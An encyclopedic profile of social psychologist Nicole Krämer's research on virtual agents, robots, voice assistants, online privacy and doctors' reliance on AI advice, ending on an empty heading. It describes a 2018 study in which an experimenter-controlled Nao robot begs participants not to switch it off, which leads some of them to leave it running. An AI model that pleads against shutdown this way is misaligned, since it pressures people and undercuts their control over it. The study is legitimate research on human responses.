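# Nicole Krämer: the career of a social psychologist of media and artificial agents

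## How did Nicole Krämer come to study artificial agents?

Nicole Krämer is a social psychologist who studies how people deal with robots, virtual agents and social media. She has been Professor of Social Psychology – Media and Communication at the University of Duisburg-Essen since 2007, and since late 2025 she has also directed the Research Center Trustworthy Data Science and Security (RC Trust). RC Trust's *Portrait of Nicole Krämer* lists her as one of the center's four founding members.

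A virtual agent is a computer-generated character on a screen whose behaviour a program controls. If a person controls the character, it is an avatar. Krämer came to both through the study of nonverbal behaviour, which is communication by gaze, facial expression, gesture, posture and distance. She needed animated figures to study how people read one another's movements, and within a few years she was studying the figures themselves.

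### Student and assistant in Cologne

According to her CV at the University of Duisburg-Essen, Krämer studied psychology at the University of Cologne from 1992 to 1997 and graduated with distinction. From 1995 she also worked there as a student assistant on a project about television that puts emotion on display. Her first listed publication, a 1997 chapter on how people communicate in emotional talk shows, came out of that project. One of her three co-authors was Gary Bente, who became her mentor.

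Krämer joined Bente's department, Differential Psychology and Social Psychology, in 1998 and stayed until 2007. Bente co-authored 11 of the 16 peer-reviewed papers on her publication list from 1999 to 2006, and she later succeeded him as editor of a journal. Since the late 1980s, he had been working on software for writing down human movement and playing it back through an animated body. Her doctorate grew out of that work.

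### Replaying a movement with one thing changed

She completed her doctorate summa cum laude in 2001 with a dissertation titled *Bewegende Bewegung. Sozio-emotionale Wirkungen nonverbalen Verhaltens und deren experimentelle Untersuchung mittels Computeranimation*, or "Moving Movement: The Socio-Emotional Effects of Nonverbal Behaviour and Their Experimental Investigation by Means of Computer Animation". The title is a pun in both languages, because a person's movements also move the people who watch them. The dissertation examines how this happens and how to study it.

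Testing whether livelier head movements make someone more likeable is difficult. A researcher could film an actor twice, once with lively head movements and once with a still head, but the actor could not hold all other behaviour constant, because people do not consciously control most of their nonverbal behaviour. In her 2008 survey chapter *Nonverbal Communication*, Krämer cites a 1997 experiment in which assistants either touched the other person or did not, and were told to keep everything else the same. Those who touched also made more nervous gestures and fewer expressive ones. Photographs and wooden manikins are easier to control, but they do not move. Video also shows the body along with the movement, so viewers may be reacting to skin colour or clothing, as Bente, Senokozlieva and colleagues (2008) point out in *Deciphering the secret code*.

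The Cologne method separates the movement from the person. It starts with an ordinary video of two people in conversation. A coder notes the position of every part of the body at fixed intervals, usually every half second, in a notation called the Bernese System. This produces a written record of the movement, comparable to a transcript of speech. Bente and colleagues estimated that the notation takes up to 200 times the length of the video, and the fine-tuning needed for animation perhaps another 100 times, so one minute of conversation could take five hours.

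Software then turns the protocol into animation. Animation programs describe a limb by its shifts and rotations along three axes. Bente explained in *Digital representation and experimental simulation of nonverbal behavior* (2000) that people find such numbers hard to read and nearly impossible to edit. The Bernese codes are closer to what a viewer sees. Bente's group wrote a converter that works in both directions, so a researcher can change one line of the protocol, such as the head's, and have a computer figure perform the whole scene again with the original posture, arm movements and timing. The figure's appearance also stays the same, and is unrelated to that of the person in the video.

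All of this is useful only if people judge an animated figure as they would a human being. Bente, Krämer, Petersen and de Ruiter tested that in *Computer Animated Movement and Person Perception* (2001). They transferred the movements of people on videotape to virtual figures, showed both versions without speech, and asked observers for their impressions of the people. As Krämer reports, the ratings of the figures did not differ from those of the original people. The result is more surprising because the figures' faces did not move, as the same four researchers reported that year in a companion paper, *Transcript-based computer animation of movement*. Observers looked at the face less than they did in the video, yet their impressions stayed the same.

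Other researchers got a similar result with better-known subjects, in an experiment described on the University of Duisburg-Essen's *Nonverbal Communication* page. They transcribed the movements of politicians from American and French television news and had one computer puppet re-enact them all. Viewers attributed nearly the same personalities to the puppet as to the politicians.

The tool let Krämer run the head-movement experiment properly. In two studies, she used an algorithm to speed up only the head movements in a protocol, and observers saw the figure with either the original or the faster movements. They rated the livelier figure more positively in a casual conversation but more negatively in one that involved a personal conflict. Since nothing else had changed, the head movements must account for the difference, and their effect depended on the situation. This is evidence against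 the popular idea that body language is a code in which each signal has a fixed meaning, and Krämer has argued against that idea ever since. The Offermann-Hergarten Foundation awarded the dissertation its prize in 2002.

### EMBASSI and the virtual programme guide

The validation study can also be read as a study of animated figures. If people form impressions of an animated figure as they do of a human being, that matters to anyone planning to put such figures into machines, as many people were around 2000. Computer scientists hoped that a character with a face and a voice would let beginners and older people operate devices simply by talking to them.

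Krämer and Bente joined that effort in 1999 through EMBASSI, a project to make home electronics and service machines easier to operate. The German Ministry of Education and Research funded it until 2003. Their part was to develop and evaluate humanlike agents. At a conference in Rostock in November 2000, Bente, Krämer and colleagues presented *Conversing with electronic devices* (2000), which described a joint approach to generating and testing the nonverbal behaviour of such agents. Krämer then took up the social psychology of evaluating agents in *Mehr als Usability* ("More than Usability", 2001), and in 2002 she published an article on whether virtual helpers can really help us.

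*Social Communicative Effects of a Virtual Program Guide* (Krämer, 2005) reports her best-known experiment from the project, in which people operated a television and video recorder at Sony in Stuttgart. Sixty-five people aged 12 to 72 each carried out three tasks, such as choosing a programme from the listings and setting the recorder. They could speak to the system or use a remote control, and could switch between the two at any time. The system answered with text on the screen, with text and a synthetic voice, or with text and a talking, humanlike agent. Three groups each had one of these versions for the first two tasks and chose freely for the third. A fourth group chose freely for all three.

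| | Text | Text and voice | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions (one person, one task) | 55 | 49 | 91 |
| Spoken inputs per interaction | 1.98 | 3.33 | 4.73 |
| "Please" per 100 interactions | 67 | 110 | 175 |
| "Please" per 100 utterances | 22 | 25 | 29 |
| Coded interactions with a personal request ("show me ...") | 1 of 34 | 1 of 42 | 12 of 79 |

People spoke to the agent more than twice as often as to the text version, a statistically significant difference (p = .001), while the text and voice versions did not differ significantly. Krämer then had two raters, who did not know which version each person had used, sort all 943 utterances into categories. Some people greeted the agent, said goodbye to it or called it "little one". A few comforted it after an error message. One participant asked it, "You do not like me, do you?" when the system kept reporting failures.

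Krämer concluded that users treated the system as a social being once it had a face. Her data support a weaker claim. Much of the extra politeness comes from people talking more, since the share of utterances with a "please" rose only from 22 to 29 per cent. Of the 27 categories she tested, three differed significantly between the versions, and one or two would be expected to do so by chance. Two of the three were repetitions, which Krämer herself attributes to the agent's face not reacting while the system was processing, so that people were probably unsure whether it had understood and said the same thing again. Free choice of version also makes the comparison less reliable, because talkative people may have picked the agent. Selection is unlikely to explain everything, though, because in the second task, where most participants had no choice, people still spoke significantly more to the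 agent than to the text version (p = .014).

People using the version with the agent were no faster, needed as many steps, and liked it no more than the other versions. The agent also led them to use longer and freer phrases than the speech recognition of the time could handle, even though they had practised the commands beforehand. Krämer doubted that the social behaviour would last. She recalled that some early television viewers did their hair on a Saturday evening before the newscaster appeared, and stopped once they got used to the fact that he could not see them.

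Krämer's first report on the experiment, written with a co-author, won the prize for the best talk by a young researcher at a Berlin workshop in 2001, and the 2005 paper won the best paper award at that year's Intelligent Virtual Agents conference.

Another EMBASSI study, *Effects of Embodied Interface Agents and Their Gestural Activity* (Krämer, Tietz and Bente, 2003), had less favorable results for agents. In it, 106 people used a video recorder that answered with text, with speech or through an agent, which gestured normally, not at all, or slightly out of step with its speech. People found the agent more entertaining than text or speech but less helpful. Its gestures made little difference, and if anything people preferred fewer of them. The study gave designers no strong reason to add an agent to a machine meant to be useful. It was more interesting for a social psychologist, because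 it meant that the dissertation's findings about the head did not simply carry over to hand gestures.

### Cambridge, Santa Barbara and the second thesis

In 2003 and 2004 Krämer was a visiting scholar and lecturer at the University of Cambridge with Tony Manstead, a social psychologist who works on emotion. Manstead had co-written a review of the dispute over whether facial expressions are the direct outcome of emotions or are made for an audience. Supporters of the second view can point to a 1977 experiment in which people who ate a salty sandwich alone showed no reaction, while those in company visibly showed disgust. Krämer, who later discussed the dispute in a survey chapter, leaned towards the second view. It suits research on agents because a designer who accepts it can make an agent smile without deciding whether it feels anything. In 2003 she and Bente published a paper whose title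 asked whether interface agents need emotions.

In September 2005 Krämer went to the University of California, Santa Barbara, where the psychologist Jim Blascovich was putting people inside an immersive virtual environment. There they met avatars that relayed another person's movements, which the researchers could alter in transmission. In one experiment, Blascovich and his colleagues artificially increased an avatar's gaze and found that the avatar became more persuasive. This approach filled a gap that Krämer acknowledges in the Cologne work, where observers had mostly watched finished recordings. The 2001 validation applies only to observers, and people who have to answer a figure may react differently.

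Krämer stayed in contact with Blascovich, who chaired the committee behind the National Research Council's *Human Behavior in Military Contexts*, a volume on basic research that might be useful to the American armed forces. The Council invited her to its workshop in 2006 as an expert on nonverbal communication, and her survey chapter appeared in the volume two years later.

Also in 2006, she completed her habilitation in Cologne, the German qualification after the doctorate that traditionally entitles a scholar to teach a subject independently and seek a professorship. It usually requires a second thesis. Hers was *Soziale Wirkungen virtueller Helfer* ("Social Effects of Virtual Helpers"), published as a book in 2008 (listed in VIAF, the international library catalogue). The helpers are agents that assist with a task, like the one on the television screen in Stuttgart. Her dissertation's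 title had presented computer animation as a means of investigating human behaviour, but five years later she was studying how animated characters themselves affect people.

The University of Duisburg-Essen appointed her to its chair of Social Psychology – Media and Communication in 2007. The chair is in the Faculty of Engineering's department of applied computer science and cognitive science, so her new colleagues included the kind of people who build agents.

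## What has her Duisburg group learned about how people treat robots and virtual agents?

Krämer's group in Duisburg studies social reactions to machines, meaning responses that people normally give to one another, such as politeness or self-disclosure. In its experiments, people have reacted socially to both virtual agents and robots, and small changes in a machine's behaviour have clearly affected their reactions. The group's boldest claim, that it hardly matters whether people think a human is behind the machine, has held up less well.

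### Psychologists among engineers

Krämer holds a psychology chair in an engineering faculty, and many of her studies test how people respond to agents built by computer scientists, often at other universities. Stefan Kopp, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, has worked with her since at least 2005, when they published an evaluation of Max, a virtual museum guide. According to her CV at the University of Duisburg-Essen, Krämer spent September 2008 at the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies, where Jonathan Gratch develops virtual humans. She went on publishing with him for at least ten years. One of their papers examines whether friendly male virtual instructors could help close the gender gap in science and engineering. Another, *Does Humanity Matter?* (Appel, von der Pütten and colleagues, 2012), compared a virtual human with a plain text chat.

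The first agent project on the chair's list is SERA (Social Engagement with Robots and Agents), which the European Union funded in 2009 and 2010. It started from the observation that it is easy to get people to engage with a robot but hard to keep them engaged, so it planned long field studies in everyday life. Sabrina Eimler and Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten worked on it with Krämer, and their publications deal with a robot rabbit and what it is like to live with an artificial health adviser.

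Rosenthal-von der Pütten, who published as Astrid von der Pütten until the early 2010s, also worked on the next two projects. In 2014 and 2015 the German research ministry funded noALIeN, which examined whether talking to a machine could help immigrants learn a language, and whether a robot would do this better than an agent on a screen. According to the title of the resulting paper, "neither helps you more or less". This fits the EMBASSI results, where a body made the machine more entertaining but no more useful.

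The more ambitious KOMPASS project, which the same ministry funded from April 2015 to September 2018, aimed to develop a virtual assistant that would accompany people with cognitive impairments through the day. The University of Duisburg-Essen lists Bielefeld University, Bielefeld University of Applied Sciences and the Bodelschwingh Foundation Bethel as partners. Kopp co-wrote several of the papers. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Carolin Straßmann studied how people of different ages respond to an agent's appearance and to dominant or submissive body language, and whether people cooperate with an agent that cooperates with them in a game.

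### Does it matter who is behind the character?

All these projects assume that people will treat an artificial character at least somewhat like a person. Researchers disagree about why. *It doesn't matter what you are!* (von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues, 2010) went through five explanations and tested two of them against each other.

They set aside three explanations for why people react socially to machines. The first is that these reactions come from some deficit, such as inexperience or a psychological problem, but many studies had found them in healthy adults. The second is that people are really addressing the programmer, which earlier experiments had examined. The third is that people treat a machine socially only until the novelty wears off, as Krämer had suspected in 2005. Nobody could test this properly in 2010, because most systems were not robust enough to run for even three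 weeks in an ordinary household.

That left two theories. Clifford Nass and his colleagues proposed the first, which they called ethopoeia. They argue that the human brain developed when only humans behaved socially, so it responds automatically to a few cues, such as language, interactivity or a role that people usually fill. People respond this way without believing that the machine is human, and they typically deny doing so. In one of Nass's experiments, participants rated a computer's performance more favorably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did. In 2009, Krämer, Kopp and two colleagues similarly found that people rated Max more highly when it asked for their opinion than when they filled in a paper questionnaire.

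The second theory is the Threshold Model of Social Influence, by Jim Blascovich, whom Krämer had visited in Santa Barbara. In this model, a character has social influence only if the encounter feels enough like communicating with someone. Believing that a human controls the character is easily enough for this. If people believe a program controls it, it has to behave very realistically to influence them.

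The theories make different predictions about a character that behaves unrealistically and that people believe to be a program. Blascovich's model implies that it should have much less social influence than other characters. In Nass's original account, it should have as much influence as any other, provided that it gives some social cues. Nass later suggested that more humanlike characteristics would bring stronger reactions, so von der Pütten and colleagues also tested a revised version of ethopoeia, in which a character's behaviour affects people's reactions but their belief about who controls it does not.

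The researchers recruited 83 people aged 18 to 65 in the Los Angeles area through the classifieds site Craigslist and paid them 20 dollars each. Participants sat in front of a screen on which a female character asked them three questions in a recorded human voice: what their most special experience was the day before, which of their characteristics they were proudest of, and what the biggest disappointment in their life had been. The researchers told half of them that the character copied the movements of another participant in another room, which would make it an avatar, and told the other half that it was a software program.

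In fact everyone met the same program, Gratch's Rapport Agent, which tracks a speaker's voice and head movements and nods at suitable moments. One version did this, with an experimenter triggering a further nod at the end of each answer. The other version breathed, blinked and shifted its posture but never reacted to what people said.

What people believed they were talking to made almost no difference. The only effect was that those who thought it was a program reported somewhat more fear and shame (p = .022). The character's nodding had three effects. People talked almost twice as much to the nodding character, 226 words on average against 119 (p = .008), and felt more strongly that they and the character were aware of each other (p = .035). They also judged it weaker and more naive (p = .018), probably because it had nodded at everything they said. Neither the belief nor the nodding changed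 how intimate their disclosures were.

Von der Pütten and colleagues rejected the threshold model. A lack of realism in the nodding character does not explain their results. If that character had been too unrealistic to reach the threshold, both versions of the supposed program would have fallen short, and people who believed their partner was human should have reacted much more strongly across the board, but they did not.

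The case for ethopoeia is weaker than the case against its rival. Its original version predicts no difference, and the researchers acknowledge that failing to find a difference cannot prove there is none. With about 40 people on each side, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large effects, of around 0.6 standard deviations. With some 20 measures, chance alone would produce about one significant result, which is as many as the belief produced. Nodding produced three, which is better evidence but not overwhelming. Von der Pütten and colleagues also do not report checking whether participants believed what they had been told about the character.

 

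A nod also shows speakers that the machine is still listening. Some Los Angeles participants may have kept their answers short because, like users of the Stuttgart agent, they could not tell whether the machine was following what they said.

Later evidence goes against the title of the 2010 paper. Fox, Ahn and colleagues (2015), in *Avatars Versus Agents*, pooled experiments of this kind and found that people respond more strongly to a character when they believe a human controls it. In studies that compare encounters with agents to the same encounters with humans, people also behave less generously towards agents and find them less likeable and less socially present. But Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, analysed 327 studies of customers and concluded that customers may be sceptical of robots, chatbots and algorithms yet value their performance.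 People do react socially to programs, but it matters to them whether they are dealing with a program or a human, and the 2010 experiment was probably too small to show this.

### Switching off a robot that objects

In a 2012 chapter, Krämer, von der Pütten and Eimler took the more cautious position that people's dealings with machines resemble their dealings with one another more than they differ from them. Switching a machine off is an awkward case for this comparison, because nobody can do it to a human being. A 2018 study led by Aike Horstmann used Nao, a small humanoid robot, to examine whether a robot's social skills and its objection discourage people from switching it off. Her co-authors included Bock, Jessica Szczuka, Straßmann and Krämer.

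Earlier experiments gave reason to expect some reluctance. In one by Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and others, people who watched a video of someone torturing a robot dinosaur became physiologically aroused and felt concern for it. Another research group had found that people hesitated three times as long to switch off a robot if it had been agreeable and clever in a game.

The 85 participants in Duisburg, nearly all of them students, thought they were helping to improve the robot's conversation. They spent about ten minutes planning a week's activities with it and then playing a question-and-answer game. An experimenter in another room secretly chose its replies. The robot was sociable with half of the participants. It joked, talked about its likes and dislikes, and claimed to have once eaten a pizza as big as itself. With the others, it only confirmed their answers and moved on. Afterwards,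 the experimenter announced over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. With half of each group, the robot then cried "No! Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was afraid of the dark.

| | Robot objected | Robot stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Left the robot on | 13 of 43 | 1 of 42 |
| Average hesitation after sociable conversation | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
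| Average hesitation after functional conversation | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

The objection made people significantly more likely to leave the robot on (p < .001), although 30 of the 43 people who heard it still tried to switch the robot off. Conversation style had no significant effect on the decision. Of the 14 people who left the robot on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six said they did not want to act against its will. Three said they had been free to choose, and two were afraid of doing something wrong.

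The hesitation times cover only people who tried to switch the robot off. The researchers had expected these people to hesitate longer with a sociable robot, but the opposite happened. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that an emotional outburst from a robot that had been strictly businesslike confused people, who then needed time to make sense of it. This is plausible, but they came up with the explanation after seeing the result. The average of 14.4 seconds also rests on only about 15 people, whose times varied widely (the standard deviation was 15.4 seconds), so a few very slow participants may account for much of it.

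It is also unclear why the robot's objection affected people. Horstmann and colleagues think it made the robot seem autonomous and therefore more alive. But the experiment had no condition in which the robot made an unemotional request, such as asking to stay on until it had finished saving data, so some participants may just have done what a voice asked. Participants also disagreed about whether the experimenter's announcement was an instruction or gave them a choice, and they knew there were cameras in the room. The researchers propose repeating the study in people's homes.

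### Voice assistants in the family

By then, millions of homes had a talking machine that worked well enough for people to keep. From April 2019 to March 2023, Krämer led IMPACT, a project on how everyday conversation with such machines affects children, adults and older people. The Volkswagen Foundation gave it 1.5 million euros, according to Bielefeld University's *When Alexa joins the family* (2023). Szczuka and Horstmann worked on it in Duisburg, and Kopp was again a partner in Bielefeld, along with the computer scientist Barbara Hammer. Alexander Roßnagel in Kassel worked on the legal questions and Arne Manzeschke in Nuremberg on the ethical ones.

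Voice assistants let researchers study what happens after the novelty wears off. For *Are Voice Assistants Becoming Family Members?* (2025), Horstmann, Strathmann and colleagues surveyed 128 parents every six months for two and a half years. Each had at least one child and one voice assistant at home. The parents reported how often they and their children used the assistant, how connected they felt to it, how much they enjoyed it, how useful and humanlike they found it, and whether they would be sad to lose it.

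Families used the voice assistant more if they enjoyed it and would miss it. Seeing it as a friend had no significant influence on use, and few parents saw it that way. The researchers conclude that parents regard the assistant as a useful and enjoyable tool and resist the idea of friendship. They recommend distinguishing fondness for a thing that is pleasant to have from feelings that satisfy a need for company.

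This is a useful correction to the laboratory studies, where people meet a machine for a few minutes and have little to distract them. But it does not refute Nass. His participants also denied treating computers socially, though their behaviour showed that they did, and a questionnaire mostly records what people are willing to say about themselves. The parents also answered for their children, who may see the matter differently. The study measured how much families enjoyed their assistant but did not manipulate it, so frequent use may have led to enjoyment as well as the other way round.

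Observing people at home can fill part of this gap. In *Alexa, You're Really Stupid*, Mavrina, Szczuka and colleagues (2022) spent five weeks following nine families who had never had a voice assistant and examined what happened when communication with it broke down. In *Alexa, shut up!*, Strathmann, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) looked at negative ways of talking to the assistant over two and a half years. Rudeness can be a social reaction too, although people also swear at devices such as printers.

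### Chatbots and artificial partners

Szczuka began studying intimacy with machines before chatbots became popular. She and Krämer published *Not Only the Lonely*, a paper on how men judge the attractiveness of sex robots, in 2017 and a paper on women's jealousy of robots in 2018. She has since turned to people who have love relationships with chatbots. She told the magazine chrismon that loneliness is not the main reason for these relationships, in an article titled *Warum verlieben sich Menschen in eine Künstliche Intelligenz?* ("Why do people fall in love with an artificial intelligence?"). Horstmann has worked with Krämer since 2023 on VEREINT, a project about technology that helps people feel close at a distance.

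The group also works on KIKI, a project that develops and tests materials to teach pre-school children about AI. The German research ministry is funding it from 2025 to 2028. One of its three lessons is that AI systems do not work like humans. If Nass is right, children could learn this and still treat a chatbot as a person, since the adults in his experiments knew they were using a computer. It would therefore be worth measuring the children's behaviour as well as their knowledge.

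The voice assistant studies have tested the old question of novelty on products that people use. The chair's list of projects and central publications includes no repeat of the 2010 or the 2018 experiment with a modern language model. Repeating the 2010 experiment would be especially informative. The Los Angeles character could ask three recorded questions and nod, and the researchers had to tell participants not to ask it anything. A current chatbot can answer questions. Its fluency supplies the cues that Nass thought sufficient and may also be realistic enough to cross Blascovich's threshold, in which case both theories predict strong social reactions to a machine. To test the theories against each other, researchers would again have to vary what people believe about their partner, but in a real conversation and with far more than 83 participants.

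## What has the group studied about social media, privacy and trust in AI advice?

Krämer's group has also studied what people reveal, hide and believe online. Its privacy research found that people who worry about their data protect it better, at least from other users. Since 2021 the group has worked on AI advice. In its main experiment, dermatologists mostly ignored a system that was more accurate than they were.

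The group did much of this work in joint projects with lawyers, ethicists and computer scientists. The dates below come from the University of Duisburg-Essen. Only WisPerMed and KIKI were still running in December 2026.

| Project | Subject | Dates | Researchers with Krämer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Forum | Privacy in digital life | Dec 2013 – Nov 2016 | Elias Kyewski, Yannic Meier, Judith Meinert, German Neubaum |
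| User-Centred Social Media | Doctoral programme | Oct 2015 – Mar 2020 | Johanna Schäwel, Judith Meinert, Magdalena Wischnewski, Thao Ngo |
| DORIAN | Disinformation online | Aug 2017 – Jan 2019 | Leonie Schaewitz |
| PRIDS | Privacy and democracy in the age of AI | Apr 2021 – May 2024 | Yannic Meier |
| DYNAMO | Disinformation in messaging services | Sep 2021 – Feb 2025 | Amancay Ancina |
| DiversPrivat | Privacy for vulnerable groups | Jun 2023 – May 2026 | Clara Strathmann |
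| WisPerMed | AI in personalised medicine | Mar 2021 – Feb 2030 | Alisa Küper, Noëlle Bender, Enis Dogru |
| KIKI | AI for pre-school children | Jan 2025 – Jan 2028 | Natalia Szymczyk |

### Being seen and staying private

The group's work on social media began with StudiVZ, a German student network that closely resembled Facebook. In *Impression Management 2.0*, Krämer and Winter (2008) gave 58 of its users a personality questionnaire and analysed their profiles. Confidence in one's ability to make a good impression was strongly related to the number of virtual friends, the amount of detail in the profile and the style of the photo. Extraversion was slightly related to how users presented themselves, and self-esteem was not significantly related. With 58 people, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.36 or more, so it may have missed a weaker effect of self-esteem.

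Someone who wants to make an impression needs an audience, which conflicts with privacy. Earlier researchers had described a "privacy paradox", in which people say they worry about their privacy but leave their profiles open. In 2005, an American team found that few of more than 4,000 students had changed the default privacy settings on their Facebook profiles. Utz and Krämer (2009), in *The privacy paradox on social network sites revisited*, used three surveys to check whether this was still true, two of them on Hyves, then the most popular Dutch network. In the table, β measures how strongly a factor is associated with stricter privacy settings after allowing for the other factors, and 0 means no link.

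| | Hyves, June 2008 | Hyves, September 2008 | StudiVZ, December 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 217 | 70 | 147 |
| Had changed the default settings | 74% | 83% | 89% |
| Privacy concern (β) | .29 | .35 | .21 |
| Belief that others restrict their profiles (β) | not measured | .33 | .31 |

Most respondents had restricted their profiles, and those who worried more about privacy had restricted them further. In the first survey, people who used the internet to shape their image had looser settings (β = −.22). On StudiVZ, people who scored higher on narcissism also had looser settings. Utz and Krämer concluded that the gap between concern and behaviour was closing, and that parents and teachers need not worry too much.

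The trend is less certain than the link with concern. Utz had found that only 30 per cent of Hyves users restricted their profiles a few months before the first survey, but her sample was different, and all the figures are self-reported. The causation behind the result for norms could also be reversed, because people who hide their profiles may assume that others do too. Neubaum, Metzger and colleagues (2023), in *How Subjective Norms Relate to Personal Privacy Regulation in Social Media*, later considered norms as a possible explanation for why people in different countries manage their privacy differently.

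A bigger limitation is that these settings hide a profile from other users but not from the company that runs the network. The later projects deal more with the company. Yannic Meier joined the chair in 2017 and completed his doctorate in 2021 on why people disclose or protect personal data. He co-wrote Privacy Forum white papers on online tracking, consent and blockchains as late as 2021, well after the project's listed end date. Much of his research with Krämer tests the "privacy calculus", the idea that people weigh the benefits of disclosure against its risks. They applied it to COVID-19 contact-tracing apps, among other things. In PRIDS, the researchers studied data that companies infer from people's behaviour. People never knowingly disclose this data, so its risks are hard for them to weigh.

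In 2009 Utz and Krämer recommended educational messages, preferably from other young people. The DiversPrivat researchers were less hopeful about education. They thought "informed consent" was too demanding for many users, especially those with little knowledge or time, so they worked on cues that would help users notice a data risk as they clicked. Strathmann led the Duisburg part of the project, which also had partners in Passau, Tübingen and Kassel.

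### What people believe online

After co-writing the StudiVZ study with Krämer, Stephan Winter worked with her from 2009 to 2013 on two projects about how laypeople choose and judge scientific information on the internet. Neubaum and Schaewitz joined for the second. They used the dispute over violent media and children as an example, and expected readers with little prior knowledge to avoid texts that gave both sides.

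Schaewitz then worked on DORIAN, which the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology led. With Jan Philipp Kluck and Krämer, she studied how comments and ratings affect belief in false news stories. The title of their 2019 paper gives the main result: "Doubters are more convincing than advocates". If so, sceptical comments are a useful defence on public platforms. They help less on WhatsApp or Telegram, where a false story can pass between friends without strangers seeing it. In DYNAMO, which was about such services, Ancina and Krämer examined why people believe and share disinformation there, and tested countermeasures such as "prebunking", preparing people for a manipulation before they meet it.

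Several of these researchers trained in User-Centred Social Media, a doctoral programme (formally a research training group) funded by the German Research Foundation (DFG) and run jointly by nine professors from psychology and computer science. Judith Meinert studied how readers use a source's expertise as a shortcut when they judge credibility. Thao Ngo collected laypeople's theories of how algorithms select their news, so that designers could explain the algorithms better, and compared how experts and ordinary users understand algorithms. Magdalena Wischnewski wrote her dissertation on how people's identities affect the way they process misinformation. Ngo and Wischnewski also studied what helps users recognise social bots (accounts run by a program).

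The pairing of disciplines clearly influenced the choice of topics, but it is harder to see in the authorship. Krämer and a single doctoral researcher wrote all seven publications that the Duisburg chair lists as central to the programme, although the computer scientists may list others. Wischnewski's later career is perhaps better evidence of the pairing's influence. She is now a postdoctoral researcher at RC Trust, where, according to the University of Duisburg-Essen, she works on trust in AI and how to measure it.

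Krämer works with Nikol Rummel, an educational psychologist at Ruhr University Bochum, on research about learning. From 2014 they studied small groups in very large online courses, and in IKARion (2016–2019) they worked on software to detect when such groups were in trouble and intervene. They also studied whether social ties help new science students succeed. In ViRaGe (2020–2023) they studied virtual reality in history teaching. The researchers worried that learners who had "visited" the past would take the simulation for an accurate record of it, so they developed an app to help learners reflect on the experience afterwards.

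### When should a doctor follow the system?

Trust in a machine is useful only if the machine is trustworthy. Appropriate reliance means following a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose a doctor judges 20 skin lesions and gets 15 right, then sees the advice of a diagnostic system that gets 16 right. In five cases only the system is right, in four only the doctor is right, and in the other eleven both are right. If she switches to the system's answer in three of the five and keeps her own in three of the four, she gets 17 right. She would have got 16 right by always following the system, 15 by ignoring it, and all 20 with perfectly appropriate reliance.

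Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a separate rate for each kind of disagreement. The doctor's relative AI reliance is 60 per cent, because she accepted good advice in three of the five cases where she needed it. Her relative self-reliance is 75 per cent, because she resisted bad advice in three cases out of four. Both rates are necessary, since a doctor who never follows the system's advice scores 100 per cent on self-reliance.

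Krämer's group studies this in WisPerMed, a research training group on AI in medicine that has run since 2021 (DFG, *Knowledge- and Data-Driven Personalisation of Medicine at the Point of Care*). It received 5 million euros from the DFG, began with twelve doctoral researchers, and focuses mainly on melanoma (IKIM, *Research Training Group "WisPerMed"*, 2021). The first period runs to August 2025 (FernUniversität in Hagen, *WisPerMed*). Fachhochschule Dortmund's *DFG funding* reports an extension of four and a half years, which matches the end date of February 2030 in the Duisburg list.

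Alisa Küper did most of the experiments. In *Mitigating cognitive bias with clinical decision support systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2023) gave 103 physicians and medical students cases designed to mislead them. Some cases invited availability bias, which is overrating a disease that comes easily to mind. For these cases, the system showed how common the diseases were, and participants changed their probability estimates significantly. Other cases invited representativeness bias, which is judging a patient by resemblance to a typical case. Information about typical cases produced no significant change. Participants' experience, their confidence, and whether they formed an opinion before seeing the information also made no significant difference. The results don't yet show whether doctors respond to the right advice.

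Küper and Krämer (2024), in *Psychological traits and appropriate reliance*, studied personality by having 250 people assign pictures to art periods with AI advice. People trusted the AI more if they generally trusted technology, liked dealing with it and felt in control of it, and this trust affected how much they relied on the advice. But the task required no knowledge of art, and their answers had few consequences.

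In the next study, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) recruited 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience. Each rated 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from benign to malignant, saw the AI's rating and could then revise their own. The researchers had set the AI to be wrong on five of the 24 and told participants it was about 80 per cent accurate.

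The advice raised the dermatologists' accuracy by one percentage point, from 64 to 65 per cent. Accepting all of it would have taken them to 79 per cent. When they had been wrong and the AI was right, they corrected themselves in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10 per cent). When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept the right answer in 487 of 569 cases (86 per cent). That second rate mostly shows that they rarely changed their minds. They gave up right answers after bad advice more often (14 per cent) than they gave up wrong answers after good advice. They moved their ratings further towards good advice than towards bad, but the difference was tiny (d = 0.1).

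The scoring makes the dermatologists look somewhat more stubborn than they were, because it counted ratings in the middle of the scale as wrong. A dermatologist who moved from "probably benign" to "unsure" about a malignant lesion got no credit. Unlike in a clinic, the participants also had no patient to examine, and the AI's errors were spread randomly across the images, whereas a real system would presumably fail more often on the difficult ones.

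Dermatologists who trusted the AI more accepted more of both its good and its bad advice. Raising trust alone would therefore not make reliance appropriate, although it would probably still have improved their diagnoses because this AI was so much better than its users. More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less. Liking technology and feeling in control of it had predicted trust in the art study but made no significant difference here. The researchers measured trust after the task, so it is unclear whether trust led people to follow the AI or whether they reported trusting it because they had followed it. Trust explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in reliance.

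Work elsewhere suggests that two obvious remedies, warnings and explanations, may not help. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which people sorted geometric shapes, or told real images from AI-generated ones, while the AI's advice got worse. Telling them to question every piece of advice made them perform worse. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration*, a dissertation from Delft, reports that explanations may give people an illusion of understanding the system, which leads them to rely on it too much. This matters for WisPerMed, since Krämer and several colleagues have published overviews of explanation methods for medical images.

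### Starting in pre-school

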